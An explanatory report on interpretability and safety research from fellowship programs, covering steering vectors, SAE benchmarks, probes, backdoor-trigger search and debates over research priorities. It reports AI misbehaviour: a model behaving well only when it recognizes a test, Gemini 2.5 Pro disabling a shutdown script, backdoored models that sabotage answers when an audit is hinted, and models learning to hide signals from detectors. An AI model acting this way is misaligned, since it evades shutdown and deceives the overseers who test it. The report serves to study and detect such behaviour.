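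1. The researchers collect multiple-choice questions in which one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't. In one, a devout Sikh asks the model which of two statements about Sikh teachings it agrees with more.
2. They make two copies of each question. One ends with the letter of the sycophantic answer and the other with the letter of the alternative, so the copies differ in a single token.
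3. They run the model on both copies and record the activations at the answer letter in one layer.
4. They subtract the second set of activations from the first and average the differences over all the pairs. The average is the steering vector v.
5. When the model answers a new question, they add αv to the activations in that layer, at every token after the user's prompt. A positive α should make the model more sycophantic and a negative α less.

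Averaging is needed because each difference contains more than sycophancy, such as the difference between the letters A and B. Suppose sycophancy adds 2 to the first activation, while the letter A adds 1 to the second and B subtracts 1. The two copies in a pair end in different letters, so their difference is (2, 2) when the sycophantic copy ends in A and (2, −2) when it ends in B. The average of these is (2, 0), which contains only sycophancy. This works if the sycophantic answer is A about as often as it is B.

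The group tested seven behaviors on Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tried every layer and found that steering worked best in the middle ones, at layer 13 and those near it in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger. The table below shows the average probability, over 50 new questions, that the larger model gave to the answer matching each behavior when steered at layer 13.

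| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

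For six behaviors, adding the vector raised the probability by 0.08 to 0.28. For sycophancy, subtracting the vector made the model less sycophantic, but adding it didn't make the model more so. The smaller model showed the same pattern, scoring 0.54 with the vector subtracted, 0.69 without it and 0.62 with it added. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that the method could consistently steer all seven behaviors on multiple-choice questions, but the sycophancy results don't fully support this.

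Adding the sycophancy vector made the smaller model's free-form answers more sycophantic, and subtracting it made them less so. GPT-4 rated the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 0.58 without steering, 1.26 with the vector added and 0.26 with it subtracted, so even the highest average was close to the bottom of the scale. In the paper's more dramatic opening example, a user proposes eating nothing but dessert, and the steered model calls this a great idea. That example used a multiplier of 2, twice the strength used for the averages. Multipliers above 2 made the text worse.

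Other results for free answers were also mixed. The refusal vector made almost no difference, with all three averages between 4.60 and 4.62. Subtracting the vector for coordination with other AIs should have lowered the score but raised it slightly, from 0.26 to 0.58.

The name "survival instinct" is misleading because, according to the instructions for GPT-4, a high score means that the model is comfortable with being shut down. In the paper's example, the model accepts being unplugged when the vector is added and objects when it is subtracted. Someone who read only the table could conclude that adding the vector makes a model resist being shut down.

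Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with instructing the model. An instruction to be correctable raised the larger model's corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, the steering vector raised it to 0.83, and the two together raised it to 0.93. For sycophancy, an instruction to be agreeable gave a score of 0.67, higher than the vector alone or the two together. They tried only a few instructions and acknowledged that better ones might exist.

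They also checked for damage to the model's general knowledge, using two-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they considered no significant effect. But guessing would give 0.50, so subtracting the hallucination vector removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing, and subtracting the sycophancy vector removed more than a third. Someone trying to make a model more honest would subtract these vectors. On a separate test of common misconceptions, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the larger model's average slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62.

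Later researchers have tried to reduce such side effects. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, another paper that MATS lists, uses an SAE to measure which features a steering vector changes, then looks for a vector that changes the intended feature and little else. It reports that this method balances steering strength and coherent text better than contrastive activation addition does. *Angular Steering* (2025), which cites Panickssery and colleagues, rotates the activations instead of adding a vector to them.

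### Telling known names from unknown ones

Panickssery and colleagues noticed that a vector calculated from the base version of Llama 2 also steered the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues found something similar while studying why a chat model sometimes responds that it doesn't know the answer and sometimes hallucinates one.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got everything wrong, and they dropped the rest. They acknowledged that lucky guesses could put some items in the wrong group.

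They then looked for SAE features that distinguished the two groups. Each feature's score was the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names on which it was active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that weren't specific to one subject, such as basketball, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "LeBron James" and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on "Michael Joordan", an invented player called Wilson Brown, and *20 Angry Men*.

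The researchers had found these features in the base model, so they tested whether the features also affected the chat model's answers. They asked Gemma 2 2B's chat version 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the "unknown" direction, the model declined to answer almost every time. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced how often the model declined, and in one example the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

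The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so adding them could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the feature's meaning. Another test avoided this problem by changing the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction. The model then declined far less often, which is good evidence that the direction contributes to the behavior. The refusal paper had already found that a single direction can control whether a model refuses harmful requests. Oscar Obeso worked on both projects.

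Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. When Gemma recalls a fact, early attention heads gather the name at its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the end of the question. The later heads paid less attention to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to a known name, which would make the facts harder to retrieve. So the direction seems to affect the recall of facts as well as the decision to answer.

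Steering had much less influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted its answers only slightly. They cautioned that recognizing names doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

Finally, they looked for a sign that a model was about to give a wrong answer. The best feature in an older, 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Given one question the model answered correctly and one it answered wrongly, this feature ranked the two in the right order about 73% of the time. That is clearly better than guessing, but the feature would miss many hallucinations and raise many false alarms.

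### Character traits, hidden tests and planted behavior

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, applies contrastive steering to character traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. A language model writes the contrasting instructions and questions from a short description of the trait, so researchers don't have to prepare a new dataset each time. The researchers used the vectors to detect and prevent changes in a model's character during training. To prevent a change, they added the unwanted trait's vector during training, which reduced the pressure on the model to develop the trait itself, and then removed the vector afterwards. Arditi was also first author of the refusal paper.

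Researchers have also used steering on models that recognize when they are being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, an ICLR 2026 paper in ML Anthology, Tim Hua, Andrew Qin, Samuel Marks and Nanda trained a model to write code in a slightly different style whenever it seemed to be in a test. They then steered it with a vector calculated from the model before this training. The steered model wrote code as it would for real users, even when the prompt made clear that it was being tested. This comes close to one of the aims Nanda sets for his MATS stream. But the researchers had created the behavior themselves, and a model that learned to recognize tests during normal training might be harder to steer.

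Another ICLR 2026 paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gives a reason to take that concern seriously. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and their coauthors, including Nanda, compared models' activations before and after training on one narrow subject. The differences revealed the subject even when the models processed unrelated text. One model was trained only on number sequences, chosen because they made it fond of cats, and "cat" was still among the top words the researchers could read from the difference. They concluded that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. A method that finds or removes a planted behavior may therefore be relying on traces that a naturally acquired behavior wouldn't leave.

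Both ICLR papers may well have come from Nanda's MATS stream, and Minder and Dumas also led the crosscoder paper, which credits MATS. But ML Anthology doesn't record fellowship programs, so the two papers aren't included in the confirmed total of nine.

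## Do benchmarks distract from safety or test it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can use it to compare methods on equal terms. Benchmarks suit short projects because a better score is a clear result to write up, but a better score may not make AI safer. Three papers by fellows bear on whether it does, two from ICML 2025 and one from ICLR 2026. They raise the number of confirmed main-conference papers from nine to twelve.

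### Two kinds of score

Some scores measure how well a method meets its technical goals, which for an SAE are to reconstruct the activations accurately and to use few features at a time. Other scores measure how well a method performs a practical task, such as detecting lies or removing a bias.

A method can improve on the first kind and get worse on the second. Suppose a layer's activations have 100 units of variance across a large collection of texts. Topic and grammar account for 99 of them, and the last unit depends on whether the speaker is lying. Two SAEs both use 40 active features per token:

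- SAE A captures 70 of the 99 units and the one for lying, so it explains 71% of the variance.
- SAE B captures 80 of the 99 units and misses the one for lying, so it explains 80%.

B has the better reconstruction score, but a lie detector built on its features could do no better than chance, while one built on A's features could work. An ordinary probe trained on the original activations could also work, and it would not need an SAE.

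The numbers are invented, but SAE training does not prevent such a case. Reconstruction error weights all variance equally, and a concept that matters a great deal for safety may account for very little of it.

### Where the usual scores misled

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, checked whether this happens with real SAEs. The project was part of MATS. By then, researchers had proposed many new kinds of SAE, and most had aimed for better reconstruction at a given sparsity. A common measure of reconstruction is the loss recovered:

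loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's average prediction error on text, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the SAE's reconstruction avoids 7.6 of the 8 units of error that zeros add, for a score of 0.95.

SAEBench includes this measure and seven others:

| Evaluation | What it measures |
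|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well one, two or five features identify a given concept, such as positive sentiment |
| Absorption | How far the main features for a first letter miss words that other features pick up |
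| RAVEL | Whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes hazardous knowledge of biology and leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the features for one category harms only the probe for that category |

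The group trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with 20 to 1,000 active per token.

On Gemma, the nested (Matryoshka) SAEs ranked fifth of seven for reconstruction when fewer than 100 features were active. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, they did best on five of the eight evaluations, including absorption and removing gender bias. The original kind of SAE had the worst reconstruction, but with more than 200 active features, its largest versions were the best at identifying a concept from a single feature.

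An SAE's size was a misleading guide too. Larger SAEs generally had better reconstruction and more interpretable features, but most kinds became worse at separating one concept from another as they grew. Only the nested SAEs generally improved. Someone who chose an SAE by its reconstruction score would have picked a large BatchTopK SAE, which is a poor choice for removing a bias.

The benchmark has its own weaknesses. The nested SAEs' advantage in removing bias didn't appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions only weakly. Sparse probing scores were noisy and close together. Only one of the existing unlearning tests could be used with Gemma 2 2B, because the model lacked enough knowledge for the others. Karvonen and colleagues also did not combine the eight results into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

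A more basic limitation of SAEBench is that it mainly compares SAEs with one another. Simpler methods did better than any SAE on several of the tasks, which Karvonen and colleagues kept to cover a range of uses. The SAE that ranks first may therefore not be worth using.

### SAEs against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also a MATS project, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs are worth using for a common task, training probes. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether a tweet is happy or whether an athlete plays basketball.

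For the SAE version, the researchers recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text and converted them into SAE features. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a simple classifier on those. They compared this classifier with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, from logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to small neural networks.

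There was a good reason to expect SAEs to help when data are scarce. An ordinary probe has thousands of numbers to weigh, and with ten training examples, many sets of weights will fit by accident. A probe that chooses among 16 meaningful features has less room to go wrong. The group therefore tried difficult conditions as well as normal ones:

- **Little data**, with as few as two training examples.
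- **Unbalanced data**, with "yes" examples making up between 5% and 95% of the total.
- **Wrong labels**, for up to half of the training examples.
- **A changed setting**, in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language.

They scored each probe by how often it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. In the normal, scarce and unbalanced conditions, they imagined a researcher who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on a set of validation examples, and then uses it on new examples. They tested whether this researcher does better when the available methods include SAE probes.

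On average, having SAE probes as an option did not help. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe looked best on 14 of the 113 datasets, but choosing it there slightly lowered the average score on new examples. With scarce or unbalanced data, the researcher chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets and still gained nothing overall. Validation examples are a poor guide when labels are wrong or settings change, so for those cases the group compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse.

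One of the failures has a clear explanation. A feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting it in English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, where guessing would score 0.50. The score dropped because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

SAEs first seemed to have other advantages, but most disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baselines. Anthropic researchers had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when both used a whole text instead of its last token. Kantamneni's group found that using the whole text raised the SAE probes' share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes in that comparison used only the last token. When the ordinary probes also used the whole text, through a method that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE share fell to 8.7%.

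Similarly, one SAE feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct, but the group then found that logistic regression could also pick out such sentences. The SAE feature still did clearly better on examples where the dataset's labels seemed wrong, which is the paper's best result for SAEs. To decide the right answers for those examples, the group used a vote among three language models, which may have made errors.

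In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group described the results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier. They also warned that how well an SAE reconstructs a model's activations may be a poor guide to its usefulness. Newer kinds of SAE had better reconstruction, but the paper reported no statistically significant improvement in probes that used them.

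These experiments can't settle whether SAEs are useful in general. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that probing is a stand-in for usefulness, and that even a perfect list of a model's features might help probes only a little. The datasets also test only for concepts that someone already had in mind. An SAE might be more valuable for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, which probing experiments wouldn't measure.

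### A benchmark with hidden triggers

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), which credits LASR Labs in its acknowledgments, is a benchmark built around a safety problem. The aim is to find natural-sounding text that makes a model misbehave, so that developers can discover the problem before release. The benchmark scores methods on how strongly the text affects the model and how fluent it is.

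The benchmark has 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the method has to write text that strongly activates a given SAE feature. In 500, it has to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a particular word becomes a more likely ending. The other ten use models with backdoors, trained to behave abnormally only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The method has to find the trigger, given only the behavior.

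The team started from an existing method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which changes a text one token at a time. EPO uses the model's internals to estimate which changes will help, and it penalises unnatural text. The team made two new versions in which another language model periodically rewrites part of the text. On the SAE tasks, the better version beat standard EPO on 60% of the features. It also beat text written by GPT-4o, which had no access to the model's internals, on almost 99% of them.

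Finding triggers went much worse. The main backdoor results cover standard EPO and an older method that ignores fluency. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never found a password of two or three tokens. This is because EPO changes one token at a time, which brings no reward until the whole password is present. EPO also failed completely with a model that gave wrong answers whenever a system log suggested an audit.

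The team improved this last result by training a probe to recognize the audit trigger and using EPO to generate text that activated the probe. The model then gave wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

Some solutions raised the score in useless ways. In one story, economists examine a politician's health plan, and the goal was to make the economists more likely to find the plan "rash". EPO inserted a garbled sentence about shingles, fever and headaches, which made the model predict "rash" in the medical sense. The team inspected the outputs by hand because they couldn't distinguish this from a real solution by the score alone.

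The benchmark is useful mainly because it puts these tasks side by side. Someone who saw only the SAE tasks might think researchers could already find the text that triggers a hidden behavior.

### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

Neel Nanda co-wrote both ICML papers and leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2025, Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported a similar test, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also needed little compute. Because of "this and parallel work", the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. The fellows' paper on probes was probably part of that parallel work, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda helped write both that paper and the team's report.

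At the start of December 2025, the Google DeepMind team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and urged more interpretability researchers to work on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), using whatever methods work. Nanda presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

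The team advises starting with a goal that would help with future AI systems, called a North Star, and then finding a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that tracks progress toward it. If the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful AI systems, a proxy task could be to train a current model to have a secret goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can discover it. The team considers a proxy task good if success would convince you that you had made progress on the North Star.

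By this standard, reconstruction error was a bad choice. The team wrote that it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress with reconstruction and sparsity. It had found SAEs with lower error but couldn't tell how low the error needed to be, or what a given improvement would let anyone do. It learned much more from tests on practical tasks. It concluded that SAEs are good for discovering unexpected things in a model, but that someone who already knows what to look for will usually do better with a purpose-built dataset.

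The team's main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind says it would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would help with exactly this kind of problem.

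The 8% warrants some caution because the vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment as well as the recognition of tests. If so, subtracting it could itself have caused some of the bad behavior the researchers measured. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely here but says it is important to check.

The team also recommends trying simple methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation without using interpretability tools on its activations.

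### What the fellows work on now

Nanda's aims for his MATS stream, such as detecting deception, fit this approach. Arthur Conmy, who leads another MATS stream, co-wrote the negative results on SAEs. Google DeepMind explains its change using a definition of mechanistic interpretability that he proposed: work that uses a model's internals to understand its behavior. The team now includes work that either uses a model's internals or tries to understand its behavior.

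Google DeepMind uses several MATS projects as examples. In one, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang addressed the risk that a model will learn to rely on a misleading cue that appears in all of its training data and that developers may be unable to remove. Their proxy task was to stop a model from learning such a cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

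Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin started without a proxy task, by comparing a model trained to reason step by step with its base model. They noticed that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". This suggested that the base model could already go back and correct itself but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

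Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso's work on known and unknown names also began as open exploration. Google DeepMind now values it more as evidence that SAEs can lead to discoveries than for its findings about hallucinations.

The Google DeepMind team advises early-stage researchers to choose a provisional proxy task, explore for a few days and then reconsider it. It also suggests a time limit on open exploration, often two weeks. These limits suit a three-month program, but they wouldn't have suited every good project. Christina Lu, a MATS fellow working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, spent a month or two with colleagues on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent a chat model's usual character. They then asked whether strengthening it could make the model harder to manipulate. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that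 the project might not have succeeded if it had started with a proxy task.

### Dangers that today's models don't have

Researchers can run proxy tasks only on models that already exist. If the worst dangers will come only from later and very different systems, success on today's tasks may reveal little about those dangers, and researchers who follow quick feedback may neglect work that would be useful later.

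*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. The author argues that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, and compares this to fixing broken software by changing settings until the problem goes away. A developer who understands why a fix works is more likely to notice in advance which changes will break it. The author expects many pragmatic methods to fail eventually.

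The essay's author still wants measurement, in particular tests of whether an explanation is correct. One such test replaces a feature's real activity with the activity its explanation predicts and checks whether the model works as well as before. On the strictest tests of this kind, every existing method scores zero, so researchers have to start with weaker ones. The essay also cites progress since 2022, when researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. The author's team has since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller components, though in models it had trained from scratch to be easy to interpret.

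A commenter on the essay added that a detector may stop working once developers use it in training, because the model can learn to hide the signal instead of changing its behavior. A fuller understanding of the model might be harder to evade.

Others objected directly to Google DeepMind's post. One commenter argued that the most important scientific discoveries rarely start with a plan for how they will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered Nanda at the NeurIPS interpretability workshop by comparing the field to glassmaking in 17th-century Venice. A post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the pragmatic approach judges interpretability methods, which take extra effort, against methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever beats those baselines, whether or not it led to any understanding.

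Another comment described a way that proxy tasks could mislead. A researcher can start a model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret plan is", and see how the model continues. This works fairly well today, but a more capable model might notice the trick. Tests on current models would then favor a method that is likely to fail later. The commenter suggested training a model to know about the trick and testing the method on that model.

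### The pragmatists' reply

Google DeepMind accepts parts of this criticism. Members of its team disagree about how much curiosity-driven research there should be, but the team thinks some of the field should do it. It doubts only that the next researcher to enter the field should choose it, because many researchers already prefer it. It also argues that long-term progress usually comes in shorter steps, and that researchers move faster when they can tell whether a step worked. The team finds models trained to have a particular property useful for testing that property but too artificial for open exploration.

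The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models. If they don't, it argues, almost all experimental safety research will lose value, including much of the more ambitious kind. For some dangers, it recommends waiting until there are models that let people study them properly. Its example is deception by future models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

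A commenter on the OpenAI researcher's essay questioned whether full understanding is possible, because AI systems contain far more detail than one person can hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes the answer, and self-repair makes this difficult in practice. The commenter didn't see how aiming only for more reliable answers than today's differs from pragmatic interpretability, but still wanted ambitious projects to continue, partly because they may apply better to very different systems.

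Much of this disagreement is about whether dangers will appear in a mild form first. The evidence from models that recognize when they are being tested supports the pragmatists. Researchers had predicted the problem for years but saw little of it before 2025, and once a real case appeared, they quickly found a partial remedy with a simple method. But they were lucky that the sign was so obvious. If the rate of bad behavior had fallen slowly, they might have attributed the drop to better training. Waiting is a reasonable policy only for dangers that are easy to notice early.

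### When a benchmark serves safety

A benchmark's subject is a poor guide to its value for safety. The paper on probes used tasks about headlines and living rooms, which have nothing to do with dangerous AI, but of the three fellows' papers, it probably did the most for safety research. It compared SAEs with the methods people would otherwise use, under conditions that should have favored SAEs, and got a result that could change plans. A team that had invested heavily in SAEs then moved much of its effort elsewhere, partly because of results like these.

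By the same reasoning, a new SAE that only improves reconstruction mainly serves publication, since nobody knows what decision the improvement should affect. SAEBench is more informative, and researchers can use it to pick an SAE for a particular job. But a paper that reports only a lead over other SAEs on SAEBench leaves out the most important comparison, which is with methods that don't use SAEs. Work on ContextBench could serve either publication or safety. Further gains at activating SAE features would be easy to publish and might add little, while a method that reliably found a three-token password would be progress on a problem that auditors could face.

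A good benchmark can also become misleading when a new model learns to recognize it. This happened with Anthropic's alignment tests, which had been informative about earlier models. The new model's score of 0% looked like success, but Anthropic's researchers discovered the problem by checking whether the tests still measured what they cared about.

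## Do the programs push safety researchers toward publishable projects?

A fellow with three months and a conference deadline has good reason to pick a problem that will give a clear result in time. Critics of the programs worry that choices like this have changed what the whole field works on. They call it streetlighting, after an old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

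### Alice and Bob

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this argument at length in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (2024). He wrote that selection favors people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things.

In his example, Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees. Both join MATS or a similar program, or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot their mistakes.

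After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly realizes that she is making no progress and switches to AI governance. Bob has small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing about the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives. But that is hard to measure, and anyone can see that Bob has produced something.

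The field can shift toward easy problems even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Suppose 100 people enter the field, half working on hard problems and half on easy ones. Every six months, 20% of the people on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones have results, and the rest leave. After a year, two people are still working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in how often people have results would eventually have the same effect.

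Wentworth's example isn't about interpretability, but this kind of selection should strongly favor a field where a researcher can test an idea in an afternoon.

But a field full of tractable projects isn't evidence that people chose the wrong ones, because easy problems would attract the most work even if they were also the important ones. To argue that the choices were wrong, Wentworth relied mostly on earlier essays by himself and others, and he said he wasn't trying to convince people who disagreed. It is also normal for scientists to give up on a problem when nobody is making progress. And Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that tractable proxy tasks are the faster way to reach hard goals.

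### Pressure from grants and colleagues

In the comments on the essay, readers discussed whether a physicist interested in alignment should apply to MATS. One reader believed some MATS projects were useless, but thought the program was a pretty good option even for a fellow who ended up with one. The fellow would hear the arguments for different research directions, and could afterwards stop choosing problems because they are easy to work on.

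A commenter called Tsvi disagreed. He argued that a useless project would use up motivation and hope that the person could have put into real research. It would also, he said, put them among people who pressure them to do tractable work, and that pressure would continue after the program.

Tsvi compared two possible futures for a newcomer. Without MATS, someone with $30,000 a year could start thinking about alignment from scratch, with a small chance of finding something nobody else would. With MATS, the same person would soon be applying for the extension, writing a proposal to the Long-Term Future Fund and wondering which organization to join. They would be choosing between linear probes, evaluations and red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) instead of asking what the problem is. The MATS stipend for winter 2027 is $19,200 for 12 weeks, well above the rate of $30,000 a year.

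Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that mentorship and criticism from peers are extremely valuable to new researchers, but he thought Tsvi had a good point about grants. He wrote that, ideally, fellows shouldn't feel pushed to write highly competitive applications so early in their careers. He wanted some of them to have unconditional funding for one to two years so they could explore without a six-month grant deadline, and said he was working on something like this.

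This is a substantial concession, because a researcher on a six-month grant has to show results within that time, and Alice needed about that long to find out that she had none. MATS now funds the extension itself for 6 to 12 months, so many fellows should not have to apply for outside funding. The money still comes with conditions, and it lasts for less time than Kidd wanted.

Fellows still have to compete for the extension. In a later discussion, a commenter suspected that this competition was why few fellows took much interest in MATS's workshops on AI safety strategy. Kidd answered that the pressure might not be that great, since MATS had accepted 75% of all fellows in the latest program into the extension. The commenter asked how many had applied. If MATS accepted about 80% of applicants, as it reports for recent cohorts, then roughly 94% of the fellows applied.

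### What fellows need for the next job

After the summer 2023 program, 75% of MATS fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Rocket and colleagues reported that over 60% did after the winter 2023–24 program. The two surveys covered different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone's publication record improved. The winter fellows faced fewer obstacles overall after the program than when they arrived. Finding mentors and collaborators had become much less of a problem, but funding had become more of one.

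MATS doesn't require a paper, but the surveys suggest that most fellows believe employers and funders want one, which gives them a reason to choose a project that will produce one. The surveys don't show how many fellows gave up a more important project as a result.

Mentors' assessments from the same winter suggest why papers feel so necessary. Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but that only 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team and only 16% could found a new safety research organization. By these estimates, at least a third of the fellows could write the paper but not get the offer.

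Earlier publications may also help people get into a program. The unsigned analysis of MATS data, whose origin is uncertain, mentions a score for publication record in the selection process, but that detail is unconfirmed and the score's weight is unknown. The Anthropic Fellows Program doesn't require publications from applicants, according to USC Viterbi's notice to students about the cohort starting in January 2027.

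### Execution or strategy

Kidd wrote that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about a fellow's ability to do research, usually in machine learning, and not about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He called this "a feature, not a bug". He also described a growing shift among mentors from theoretical to empirical research.

Kidd was replying to a critic from Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, who thought that the typical MATS fellow had become worse with each of the last few cohorts. The critic claimed that by the end of a program, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd said that this didn't match his experience, but he was willing to bet that fellows now spend much more of their time on experiments, compared with reading about strategy, than they did three years earlier, a change he thought was good.

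Kidd pointed to mentors' ratings, the jobs fellows get and their scores on coding tests as evidence that quality was rising. He also cited MATS's acceptance rate, which fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic replied that when more people compete for places, more of them learn to look good on whatever the program measures, so a lower acceptance rate might even make the problem worse. Mentors' ratings, the critic added, could also be rising because MATS has more mentors who mainly want machine learning skills and has become good at finding people with those skills.

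Kidd and the critic both relied on their own impressions of whether fellows understand the risks. They largely agreed about what mentors want. The critic accepted that a researcher can often learn strategy and research taste on the job, but was pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care much about the danger. Kidd pointed out that most of the technical mentors the critic admired also seemed to care mainly about research ability.

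MATS's coding tests are an example of selection for execution. In winter 2023–24, MATS used a commercial test of general programming skill for its empirical machine learning streams. Rocket and colleagues reported that 40% of the accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. Mentors still turned down some people with perfect scores and accepted others with lower ones. MATS could afford to test only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, and mentors picked whom to test. It planned to test more widely in later rounds, even though such scores, as noted above, hardly predict mentors' later ratings.

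Mentors have their own reasons to want fellows who work fast. In the winter survey, 95% said that an additional fellow would take time away from their own projects. A fellow who can run the mentor's experiments gives back some of that time, but one who spends three months thinking about a hard question may not.

One MATS mentor tried to counter the push toward publishable projects. After looking at the posters at the end of a recent program, the mentor thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow investigations, though deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months. The mentor had once done an internship that consisted mostly of sitting and thinking about AI safety. It led to some blog posts and nothing that would impress an employer, but it seemed to encourage deeper thinking later.

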